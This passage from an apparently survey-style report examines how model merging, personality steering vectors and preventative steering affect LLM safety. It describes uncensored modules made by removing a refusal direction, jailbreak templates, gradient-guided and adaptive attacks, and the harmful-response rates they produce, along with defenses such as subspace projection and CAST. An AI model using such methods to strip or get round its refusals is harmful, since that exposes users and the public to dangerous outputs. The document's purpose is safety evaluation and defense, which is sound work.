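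### Why trained rewards blend smoothly

Personalized Soups builds on an earlier method. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning several times from the same starting weights, each time toward a different reward. For news summaries, one reward scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then mixed the trained weights in different proportions. Their working hypothesis was that for every reward $R_k$ and all shares $\lambda_i$ that sum to one,

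$$R_k\Bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Bigr) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

In other words, a half-and-half mixture should be at least as complete as the two models are on average, and at least as accurate.

This held for summaries, answers to technical questions, film reviews and general assistance. The mixtures also performed similarly to models trained directly on weighted combinations of the two rewards, doing slightly worse on news summaries and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts.

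Rame and colleagues prove that the hypothesis approximately holds when the rewards are quadratic and their matrices of second derivatives share the same axes, which they consider reasonable if training keeps the weights close together. A short calculation shows the reason for a single reward. Let $d = \theta_1 - \theta_2$, and let $H$ be the reward's matrix of second derivatives. If the reward is quadratic, then

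$$R\bigl(\lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2\bigr) - \bigl[\lambda R(\theta_1) + (1-\lambda)R(\theta_2)\bigr] = -\tfrac12\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,d^\top H d.$$

Near its maximum, a reward curves downward in every direction, so $d^\top Hd$ is negative or zero and the mixture scores at least as well as the average. Training pushes the weights toward a maximum of the rewards it uses, but none of these rewards involved refusing. Safety training may have left the shared model near a maximum for refusing too. If so, the same argument would apply to refusing, as long as the modules don't move the weights far. The experiments didn't test this, since they measured only rewards and standard text-quality scores.

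The smoothness can fail for abilities that training didn't target. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes mixtures of a model trained to predict which images people prefer and the model it started from. Accuracy on preferences stayed above the straight line between the two models, as the hypothesis predicts. Visual understanding fell below the line and was especially poor when the mixture contained only a little of the trained model. Preference training doesn't target refusals either, so a developer can't infer from a smooth preference curve that refusals will change smoothly.

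Later work has mostly used the same kind of measures. In *LiNeS*, Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024) repeated the summary experiment with LLaMA-2 7B and scored the summaries on human preference and faithfulness to the original post. They improved both scores by multiplying the merged weight change by a factor that rose from 1 in the first layer to 2 in the last. The factor averaged 1.5, so some of the gain may come from the larger overall change rather than from how it was distributed across layers.

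*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a way to set the merging weights for an individual user. The method shows a simulated user pairs of answers, infers from the choices how much that user values each reward, and uses those values as the weights. If a developer included a model trained for harmlessness in the mixture, the same procedure would set its weight too. A user who kept choosing the livelier answer could lower that weight, even if none of the pairs involved a harmful request.

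### Personality vectors

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) worked with the five traits psychologists often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues showing a high or a low level of each trait, which gave ten models and ten task vectors. They then added a single vector to the original model at strengths from 0.1 to 2. The model's score on a personality questionnaire followed the strength closely, with a correlation above 0.9. Agreeableness, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

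When Sun and colleagues merged five vectors at once, one for each trait, the average correlation fell to 0.58. Adding DARE raised it to 0.65, but describing the personality in the prompt alone gave 0.83. They attribute the weaker control to overlap between the vectors, many pairs of which had cosines above 0.3. The narrow range of strengths in these merges may also explain some of the drop, since correlations tend to be lower when the strengths vary less. They kept each strength between 0.1 and 0.4 because instruction-following suffered when the five strengths summed to more than 2.

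The vectors seem to encode something besides the traits. In Sun and colleagues' figures, all ten subtractions lowered the trait score, although they report that subtracting a low-trait vector raised it. Subtracting the vector for low agreeableness, for example, lowered agreeableness from 4.24 to 3.60. The models also began to answer with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The ten vectors may therefore share a component that moves the model away from its usual assistant voice. If refusals depend partly on that voice, adding any of the vectors, even one for a pleasant trait, could weaken them.

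Sun and colleagues measured questionnaire answers, word use and instruction-following, but their main experiments did not test refusals. They warn that very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism can make the tone slightly aggressive. At strength 2, the low-agreeableness model described itself by saying "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game". This does not show whether the model would also help with a harmful request.

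### Diluting the safety training itself

Averaging can weaken safety training without any conflict between modules. Let $\theta_b$ be the base model before post-training, and $\tau_s$ the change that post-training makes, safety training included. Suppose someone trains a module $\tau_m$ on the base model and averages the result with the safety-trained model. The merged weights are

$$\tfrac12(\theta_b + \tau_s) + \tfrac12(\theta_b + \tau_m) = \theta_b + \tfrac12\tau_s + \tfrac12\tau_m,$$

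so the safety training now acts at half strength. A module trained on the safety-trained model and added to it leaves $\tau_s$ whole. Personal adapters should normally be of this second sort.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, reduced the overconfidence caused by post-training by applying post-training at partial strength. They mixed base models with their instruction-tuned chat versions, varying the proportions in steps of a tenth. With 90 percent of its post-training, Gemma-3-12B was less overconfident than the full chat model and scored 41.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam, compared with 39.8 percent. It followed 76.2 percent of checkable instructions, compared with 77.1 percent for the full chat model.

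Safety on ToxiGen, a test concerned with hate speech, changed far more. Higher scores are safer:

| Share of post-training kept | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (chat model) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Removing a tenth of the post-training eliminated almost two-thirds of Gemma's safety advantage over the base model and all of Qwen's. A developer who chose the mixture by exam scores and instruction-following would have seen a slight improvement and missed the loss of safety.

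The sudden drop may partly come from the test. Gemma's score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 for every mixture with up to half of the post-training, which looks more like a model giving the same answer to every item than a gradual change in what it writes. ToxiGen also doesn't measure refusals, so they could fade more slowly.

Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, stayed nearly flat, between 56 and 59 percent for Gemma and between 58 and 63 percent for Qwen. This is not very reassuring, because the base and chat versions of each model scored within three points of each other before merging. Post-training had changed the models' refusal behavior much more than their knowledge, and a knowledge test can't detect a loss of refusals.

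The paper argues that the base model is a "safety floor" because anyone can download it and no mixture is less safe. On ToxiGen, all nine Qwen mixtures scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model, so the claim isn't strictly true even by the paper's own measure. The base model is also the wrong comparison for a company that would otherwise have served the chat model.

### One module in 120 merges

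Song and Zheng recommend that developers attack merged models deliberately as well as run benchmarks on them, because combining weights may create new weaknesses. SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark from August 2026, does both. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merged models, covering every combination of:

- three safety-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B;
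- two modules, a harmless LoRA adapter for maths and a public "uncensored" model whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse;
- four merging rules, namely task arithmetic, linear mixing, TIES, and TIES with DARE;
- five strengths from 0.2 to 1.

Neither module expresses a user's tastes, so the results apply to preference modules only by analogy.

Every merged model received the 400 requests in HarmBench as a static test. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both flagged it. On 100 answers that Ma and colleagues marked by hand, this rule's agreement with them beyond chance was 0.66. One of the judges did better alone, at 0.78, and using only that judge didn't change the main conclusions. The table gives harmful-response rates, with the lowest and highest across all rules and strengths:

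| Model | No module | Maths module | Uncensored module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 8.3–18.0% | 24.2–61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 6.0–8.3% | 17.7–55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 50.0–66.5% | 50.7–65.2% |

The maths module never raised the rate on Qwen or Llama, but on Mistral it raised the rate about as much as the uncensored module did. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's initially weak safety training, which any merge could weaken further. This is plausible, but Mistral is their only example of a model with weak safety training.

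The maths module probably had little effect on static refusals in the two strong models, Qwen and Llama. Their apparent safety gain is largely a judging artefact. Most of it came from HarmBench requests for copyrighted text, where the two judges often flagged the answers as violations. HarmBench's official check, which looks for word-for-word copying, flagged none of the copyright answers that Ma and colleagues rechecked.

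Even that may not hold for maths modules in general. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model Ma and colleagues used. Their maths dataset was different, and their training settings and safety tests may have been too. Developers therefore have to test each module, because its subject alone doesn't predict its effect on safety.

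The uncensored module's strength predicted the harmful-response rate fairly well. Under task arithmetic, Qwen's rate rose from 19.5 percent to 27, 33, 46, 58 and 60 percent at the five strengths, staying within six points of a straight line between the first and last values. So refusals can decline gradually, unlike the ToxiGen scores.

The choice of merging rule hardly mattered. At any given strength, the four rules gave rates within 3.5 points of one another. But each merge added only one module, so TIES had no conflicts between modules to settle. With a single module, linear mixing is even the same operation as task arithmetic:

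$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{ft}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\tau.$$

The measured rates for these two rules still differ by up to 2.6 points, so most of the variation between rules is probably noise. By contrast, when Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters, TIES preserved maths accuracy much better than plain addition.

The 120 merges therefore measure main effects at five strengths, but not interactions. Researchers have built adapters for image generators that look harmless individually but misbehave when combined (*LoRango*, 2026), so testing each adapter separately does not show that the combination is safe.

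### The same static score, a different weakness

Ma and colleagues then attacked some of the merged models, using a random sample of 50 HarmBench requests. They used four types of test: an automated search guided by the model's gradients, six public jailbreak templates, a second language model acting as the attacker, and a multi-turn conversation. The templates are fixed, so strictly speaking that test isn't adaptive.

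With the maths module at strength 0.6, Qwen and Llama looked almost equally safe on the static version of these 50 requests, giving harmful answers to 10 and 6 percent of them respectively. The automated search raised the rates to 28 percent for Qwen and 12 percent for Llama. When the search ran five times as long, Qwen's rate reached 40 percent and Llama's stayed at 12 percent. Mistral already gave harmful answers to 64 percent of the static requests, and the search didn't raise that rate.

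To see whether the contrast was general, Ma and colleagues added three more models and used the templates on them:

| Model | Static, no module | Static, maths module | Templates, no module | Templates, maths module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 8% | not reported | 22–24% |

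Gemma had by far the lowest static rate, yet it gave harmful answers to 60 percent of requests when the templates were used. Phi-4-mini had a higher static rate but hardly got worse with the templates. A low static rate was therefore a poor predictor of how well a merged model would resist attacks.

Most of this weakness existed before merging. Gemma and the smaller Qwen model did slightly worse without the maths module than with it. A developer who attacked only the merged model might blame the module for a fault in the shared model.

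The larger Qwen model may be an exception. Its rate under the templates rose from 54 percent to 70 percent with the maths module, a difference of eight requests out of 50. This could be chance, or the merge could have caused damage that a static test would have understated.

Ma and colleagues decided in advance to report a general gap between static and adaptive rates only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap averaged 20 points on the smaller Qwen model but 3 on Llama and 1 on Mistral, so it wasn't general. They acknowledge this and report the narrower finding that static safety doesn't predict safety under attack.

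Two details complicate that finding. First, the ranking of models depends on the attack. The automated search succeeded on only 4 percent of requests with the merged Gemma model but on 32 percent with Phi-4-mini, the reverse of their order under the templates, so "robust" here means robust to particular tests. Second, one of the six templates, used alone on the merged Qwen model, produced harmful answers to 74 percent of requests, more than the 70 percent for the whole set. A static test that included this template would have exposed the weakness, so using more varied prompts may matter as much as adapting them to each model.

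### The overlap signal and its limits

Ma and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the weights. For each model, they took a public copy whose maker had removed its refusal direction and subtracted that copy's weights from the original's. In each layer, they kept the few output directions along which the difference was largest. These directions form their safety subspace $S$. A module's overlap is the share of its task vector that lies within it:

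$$\text{overlap}(\tau) = \frac{\|P_S\,\tau\|^2}{\|\tau\|^2},$$

where $P_S$ keeps the part of $\tau$ inside $S$ and discards the rest. The calculation needs no harmful requests and no merging.

The subspace affects refusals. Removing only its strongest direction from Qwen raised the harmful-response rate from 20 to 64 percent and left maths and general knowledge almost unchanged. Modules for maths, code, medicine, finance and law all had overlaps of about 0.001, which is no more than chance, since a random change would have an overlap of about 0.002 with eight directions out of 4,096. The uncensored module had an overlap of 0.99, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the module and the copy that defines $S$ were made with the same recipe.

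Their repair, SubSafe-Merge, removes the overlapping part of each module before adding it:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(I - P_S)\,f(\tau_i),$$

where $f$ stands for whatever the merging rule does to a task vector. With the uncensored module at strength 0.6, the repair lowered Llama's static harmful-response rate from 31 percent to 18 and its rate under the automated search from 34 to 16, without hurting maths scores. On Mistral it returned the static rate to that of the original model, but the rate under the search only moved from 68 to 66 percent. Nor did it remove Qwen's weakness to the templates, which succeeded on 76 percent of requests both with the repaired merge and with no module at all.

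It works much less well on modules from other sources. The table shows static rates for four modules merged into Qwen, which has a rate of 20 percent by itself:

| Module | Overlap | Plain merge | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed by the same recipe | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Refusal removed by another recipe | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Harmless general instructions | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
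| Uncensored by further training | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The last module is as dangerous as the first, but its overlap is as low as that of a maths module. Ma and colleagues found the same problem in six public uncensored versions of Qwen. Five answered between 42 and 68 percent of harmful requests, and their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. When Ma and colleagues used the overlap and related measurements to predict how much a merge would raise the harmful-response rate under attack, they did no better than chance. They present the signal as a detector for one recipe and a way to decide what to test first, not as a substitute for testing.

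The row most relevant to preference modules is the one for harmless general instructions. Ma and colleagues trained that module on Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests and answers, yet it raised the harmful-response rate by eight points. Its effect lay almost entirely outside $S$, so the repair had almost nothing to remove. The blunt user's module would also be trained on harmless answers and would probably overlap little with $S$, whether or not it weakened refusals.

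## Preferences applied as steering vectors

A steering vector does not change the model's weights, so checks on weight changes, such as Ma and colleagues' overlap signal, cannot screen it. An engineer can instead compare the vector with the refusal direction, since both are directions in the model's activations. In experiments from 2026, this comparison often predicted whether a vector would make the model refuse more or less, but it missed much of the damage. Most of the tested vectors represented personality traits or dispositions, and none came from a real user's preferences.

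### Computing and adding a trait vector

Like the bluntness vector described earlier, a trait vector is an average difference in one layer's activations $h$. An engineer can compute it from $N$ pairs of texts that differ in the trait and in as little else as possible, one showing the trait (+) and the other its opposite (−):

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\bigr).$$

A negative strength $\alpha$ pushes toward the opposite trait, and several traits combine by addition:

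$$\tilde h = h + \sum_t \alpha_t v_t.$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the second was the refusal direction. If activations average (3, 1) for blunt answers and (1, 2) for polite ones, the bluntness vector is the difference, (2, −1), and adding it lowers the refusal coordinate by 1. A brevity vector of (1, −1) also lowers it by 1, so adding both lowers it by 2. Shifts along the refusal direction therefore add at the steered layer, but as with merged weights, their effects on the refusal rate don't necessarily add.

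The sum of two steering vectors also tends to be longer than either one. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1, for example, add up to one of length 1.41. A combined personality may therefore change behavior more simply because its vector is longer.

### Do personality traits add up?

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that traits combine much as vector algebra suggests. They made ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the five personality traits that Sun and colleagues used. To make them, they contrasted the model's own answers to the same questions under opposite instructions.

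To test a combination, they kept an "outgoing" vector at strength 1 and varied a "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Extraversion stayed between 84 and 86 while agreeableness rose from 85 to 98, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the two vectors are causally independent. But the outgoing vector was on throughout, so this test alone can't show whether it changes what the compassionate vector does. Another of their experiments, with the compassionate vector alone, provides the comparison:

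| Strength of the compassionate vector | Agreeableness, outgoing vector off | Agreeableness, outgoing vector on |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |

Adding the compassion vector had about the same effect on agreeableness whether the outgoing vector was on or off, though scores were already near the maximum. Subtracting the compassion vector lowered agreeableness by 19 points with the outgoing vector off, but by only 6 with the outgoing vector on. If both experiments used the same questions, as the matching scores at strength 0 suggest, the interaction between the two vectors is 13 points.

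The study reports safety results for single traits but not for sums of them. On AdvBench, the unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3 percent of requests. An "inventive" vector raised that to 29.8 percent and a "careless" one to 29.1, while "nervous" lowered it to 21.1 and "consistent" (a liking for routine) to 20.5. With 520 requests, differences of this size are close to what chance could produce, so single traits did little harm to this model's safety.

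Sums of vectors matter because Feng and colleagues also built a system that computes a new sum for each message. Before replying, the model reads a description of a person and the latest message, then predicts a strength between −2 and 2 for each of the five traits. The software drops any strength from −0.5 to 0.5, adds up the remaining vectors, and steers the reply with the result. In one scenario, a food truck owner with a growing queue gets an invitation to join a trade association, and the steered reply sounds appropriately stressed. A judge model chose the steered replies in 73 to 91 percent of comparisons, depending on which model was steered.

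These tests used descriptions of fictional characters that the model had to play. A service could adapt the method to a real user by supplying a summary of how she likes to be answered. It might then turn down the model's agreeableness when the blunt user asks about chicken, but leave it unchanged when she mentions a death in the family. The developer would find this hard to test in advance, because even if each trait's strength were limited to five whole numbers, five traits would allow 5⁵ = 3,125 settings.

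### Twenty-five personalities, prompted and steered

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested the safety of summed trait vectors. They defined 25 personalities: ten with a single trait raised or lowered, ten combinations, four based on narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits, and a neutral one. They prompted four models with a description of each personality, about 50 words long, either alone or with five harmless example exchanges. They also steered the models toward every personality except the neutral one, using trait vectors of length 1 at strength 1 in eight layers.

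Each model then received about 380 harmful requests on eight subjects. With repeated runs for the prompted versions, this made 5,568 judged conditions, 4,800 prompted and 768 steered. A condition is one personality, given by one method to one model, on one subject in one run. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, marked the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three automated judges 90.5 percent of the time on a sample. The table gives average harmful-response rates:

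| Model | Neutral prompt | Personality described | Description plus examples | Personality steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

When its prompt described someone conscientious and agreeable, Llama gave harmful answers to 3.7 percent of requests, one of the lowest rates of any personality. When it was steered toward the same two traits, the rate was 81.8 percent, the highest of all. When asked how to plagiarize without getting caught, the prompted model refused, while the steered model called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and offered strategies. For carelessness, the rate was lower with steering (29.5 percent) than with prompting (41.4 percent).

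The conscientiousness vector alone gave 77.2 percent and the agreeableness vector alone gave 72.3 percent, so this large reversal isn't mainly an interaction. Testing either vector by itself would have exposed the danger, but a developer who tested the personality as a prompt and then shipped it as a vector would have been misled.

Steering probably didn't raise the rate of harmful answers from 4 percent to 82 just by expressing the personality more strongly than the prompt did. To compare the two, Li, Yang and colleagues had another model rate how strongly the traits showed in answers to 50 everyday prompts. Of five steering strengths, 1.0 came closest on average to the effect of prompting, and at that strength the conscientious and agreeable model gave harmful answers to 81.8 percent of requests. The match was looser than average for this personality, with a gap of 0.41 on a scale from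 −2 to 2, and a strength of 0.75 would have matched slightly better. But in a separate test of five personalities, this one was at least as dangerous as the careless one at every strength from 0.25 to 2.

The effect doesn't carry over to every model. On Gemma-3-27B, all 24 steered personalities scored between 9.5 and 11.7 percent, and on the larger Qwen model they scored between 1.5 and 5.2 percent. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret this as robustness to steering, but the steering may have been too weak to have an effect, since these rates are about the same as with the neutral prompt. Activations differ in size between models, so a push of length 1 can be large in one and negligible in another, and the strength check covered only Llama. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reproduced the reversal. The conscientious and agreeable personality gave harmful answers to 6.3 percent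 of requests when prompted and 51.2 percent when steered at strength 1, although the steered test covered only half the subjects.

The clearest interactions are in Qwen3.5-9B. Its single-trait vectors were all fairly safe, with rates of 2.5 to 8 percent, but some of their sums were not. The table compares each sum with the rate expected if the separate effects simply added, taking the neutral prompt's 2.8 percent as the base:

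| Steered combination | Expected from single traits | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious, agreeable | 8.7% | 23.5% |
| Careless, disagreeable | 9.7% | 25.0% |
| Conscientious, extraverted, disagreeable | 5.7% | 44.5% |
| Open, introverted, agreeable | 11.2% | 1.3% |

Adding the effects in log-odds doesn't remove these gaps either. Each figure comes from a single run, but with nearly 400 requests, the difference between 6 and 44 percent is too large to be due to chance in the choice of requests. Greater vector length doesn't explain it, because the conscientious, extraverted and disagreeable vectors partly cancel, and their sum is shorter than that of the conscientious and agreeable pair. A developer who had approved all ten single-trait vectors for this model would have had no warning of this result. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that combinations behave nonlinearly here, but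 give this much less attention than the reversal on Llama.

### What the refusal direction explains

For Llama, they offer a partial explanation. Of the five trait vectors, conscientiousness points furthest away from the refusal direction, and neuroticism is the only one that points toward it. Their own figures allow a closer check. The cosines below are averages over 17 layers, and the rates are for steering with one trait at a time:

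| Trait | Cosine with the refusal direction | Harmful responses, trait turned up | Harmful responses, trait turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.09 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The sign of the cosine between a trait's vector and the refusal direction correctly predicts which end of the trait is more dangerous for four of the five traits. The exception is extraversion, whose vector is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

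But turning conscientiousness down raised the harmful-response rate from 3.8 percent with the neutral personality to 29.5 percent, although movement along the refusal direction alone should have made the model refuse more. All ten vectors raised the rate, to 53 percent on average. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations at all, whichever way the vector points. In the second-order formula for a safety score, the cosine can serve as a proxy only for $g^\top v$, which changes sign when $v$ does, and not for $\tfrac12 v^\top Hv$, which keeps its sign.

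A test with random vectors of the same length as the preference vector would show how much damage steering does regardless of direction. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering in even random directions could break a model's safety.

### Asking for JSON

The main experiments in *Steering Externalities* used two vectors that a developer might apply to please users. One makes the model more compliant. It is derived from harmless instructions, each paired with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful answer. Applying this vector is close to deliberately reversing the refusal direction, so a drop in safety is unsurprising. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vector raised the harmful-response rate on HarmBench from 2 to 38.5 percent.

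The other vector makes the model answer in JSON, a format that programs can read. It is a better test of a harmless preference, because nothing in its construction concerns refusing. Xiong and colleagues subtracted the activations on ordinary requests from those on the same requests with a JSON instruction added. The strength adjusts itself to each input:

$$c = \bar z - h\cdot u,$$

where $u$ is the JSON vector scaled to length 1 and $\bar z$ is the average value of $h\cdot u$ when the prompt asks for JSON. If that average is 5 and the current activation has a value of 2, the software adds 3.

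The JSON vector worked moderately well, raising the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were valid JSON from 61 to 74 percent. It also raised the harmful-response rate on the 400 HarmBench requests from 0 to 11.5 percent. Under an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, the rate was 77 percent without steering, 89 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the compliance vector. Under two other adaptive attacks, the JSON vector raised the rate by less, from 10 to 14 percent and from 20 to 26 percent. Each of those two tests used only 50 requests, so the increases represent two and three more harmful responses.

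Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to how the answer opens. When they compared the steered and unsteered models token by token, the predictions differed most in the first few tokens, where safety training also has most of its effect. A JSON answer typically opens with a brace, and a refusal with something like "I'm sorry". Steering itself may not be the cause, though, because a model that got the JSON instruction in its prompt might also open with a brace and go on to comply.

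They also found that both vectors moved the activations on harmful requests toward those on harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map, about 60 percent of the harmful requests crossed the line between the two groups. Such maps distort distances, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### How well similarity to refusal predicts the damage

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts its effect on safety. They used six models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors represented dispositions such as sycophancy, openness, awareness of being an AI, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, either plain or in one of two fixed jailbreak templates. One template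 forbids apologies and disclaimers, and the other requires the model to begin its reply with a set sentence.

On plain requests, steering typically changed the harmful-response rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made the models less safe. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made them safer but also made them refuse many more harmless requests. A vector's effects are therefore hard to predict from the name of its trait.

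The cosine was a much better guide. For each vector, Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured how fast the harmful-response rate changed with strength, using the two ends of the range they tested:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{rate}(1.5) - \text{rate}(-1.5)}{3}.$$

With the set-sentence template, the cosine explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in slopes between vectors on five of the six models, but only 2 percent on the sixth, Qwen 3B. Judging from the reported statistics, there were only about nine vectors per model, but five fits this close are unlikely to be due to chance.

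However, the slope leaves out any damage that a vector does in both directions, because subtracting one end from the other cancels it. This damage can be large on Llama-3.1-8B. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports that steering the model at strength 1.5 raised the success rate of one adaptive attack by 29.9 points on average, and steering it at −1.5 raised the rate by 23.6. The slope would be about 2 points per unit of strength, which looks nearly harmless. The cosine may therefore predict slopes very well but be a poor guide to whether a vector is safe.

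As a more direct test of cause, Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted from each vector its component along the refusal direction and steered with the remainder, $v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$. If the removed component had caused all the changes in safety, those changes should have disappeared, but on the five larger models they shrank by only 15 to 25 percent on average. The researchers suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Damage that occurs in both directions would be a third reason. An engineer who finds that the blunt user's vector has a negative $v\cdot\hat r$ should expect safety problems, but she can't make the vector safe just by setting that number to zero.

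### Separating the safety cost from the useful part

Li and Kasneci, who both worked on the pitfalls study, reply that most of the safety cost can be removed if one looks for the right direction. Their method, CAST, starts from a finished steering vector and learns a unit vector $\hat b$ to take out of it:

$$v^* = v - (v\cdot\hat b)\,\hat b.$$

Training adjusts $\hat b$ and aims to make the steered model give typical refusal words, such as "cannot", at least as much probability on harmful requests as the unsteered model does. It does so under two constraints. The model's answers must stay close to those with the original vector on prompts where the trait should show, and refusals must not increase on harmless prompts. The training algorithm raises the weight on a constraint when that constraint is violated and lowers the weight when it is met, so nobody has to balance the goal and the constraints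 by hand.

They tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), at strength 1. The table gives average harmful-response rates over plain requests and six attacks:

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
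| Learned direction removed (CAST) | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The worst single result on Llama fell from 51.2 to 8.3 percent. Three of the six attacks were adaptive attacks that Li and Kasneci had not used in training, so the learned direction works on more than familiar prompts. The corrected vectors kept 88 to 113 percent of the original change in behavior on average, though only about 75 percent on Qwen2.5-14B when steering toward the trait. False refusals on borderline harmless prompts rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vector.

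This is good evidence that the harm can be reduced, but "separable" may be too strong a word. When Li and Kasneci corrected a Llama vector without either limit, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended trait disappeared. They describe the harmful component as "tightly entangled" with the parts of the vector that carry the trait and appropriate refusals. The two limits seem to help training reach a workable compromise rather than fully separate the safe parts from the unsafe ones.

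It is also uncertain whether corrected vectors stay safe when added together. Each has its own learned direction. If $\hat b_1$ is the direction removed from the first vector, the sum satisfies

$$(v_1^* + v_2^*)\cdot\hat b_1 = v_2^*\cdot\hat b_1,$$

which needn't be zero, so the second vector can put back what the correction took out of the first. A developer could apply the correction to the finished sum, but would then need a new training run for every combination. For a system that chooses new strengths with each message, that would be impractical.

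### Steering only during training

A developer can also use *preventative steering*, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, while fine-tuning a model on data that would teach that trait, then removes the vector before anyone uses the model. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the data. Similarly, adding a line about an evil assistant to the training examples reduced emergent misalignment. Preventative steering could help with preference modules if a user's history teaches the model to flatter her as well as to match her tone.

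Earlier tests of the method had checked that models kept their general knowledge, but not whether they still refused. In a November 2026 audit, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). They varied the strength of the matching vector from 0 to 3. Exam scores changed little, while safety sometimes changed a great deal. These are the harmful-response rates on HarmBench after training:

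| Model | Hallucination data, no vector | Hallucination data, strength 3 | Sycophancy data, no vector | Sycophancy data, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

With the hallucination data, steering made all three models much safer, even though they still hallucinated in at least 70 percent of the trait test. Much of this gain probably offsets damage from the data itself, since without the vector, models trained on the hallucination data gave harmful answers far more often than those trained on the sycophancy data. The gain didn't grow steadily with steering strength. Llama's rate of harmful answers was lowest, at 14.5 percent, at strength 2.25 and then rose.

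With the sycophancy data, the result depended on the test. Llama became slightly less safe on HarmBench but complied with fewer of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set that mixes safe and unsafe requests. Qwen2.5-14B stayed level on HarmBench and improved on a third benchmark, where a lower score is better, from 67 to 61 percent. But its compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59 percent. Every figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise. The 17-point rise on XSTest is less likely to be, and a developer who had tested Qwen only on the other two benchmarks would have concluded that steering was harmless or even helpful.

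## Whether weights can show in advance that safety will fall

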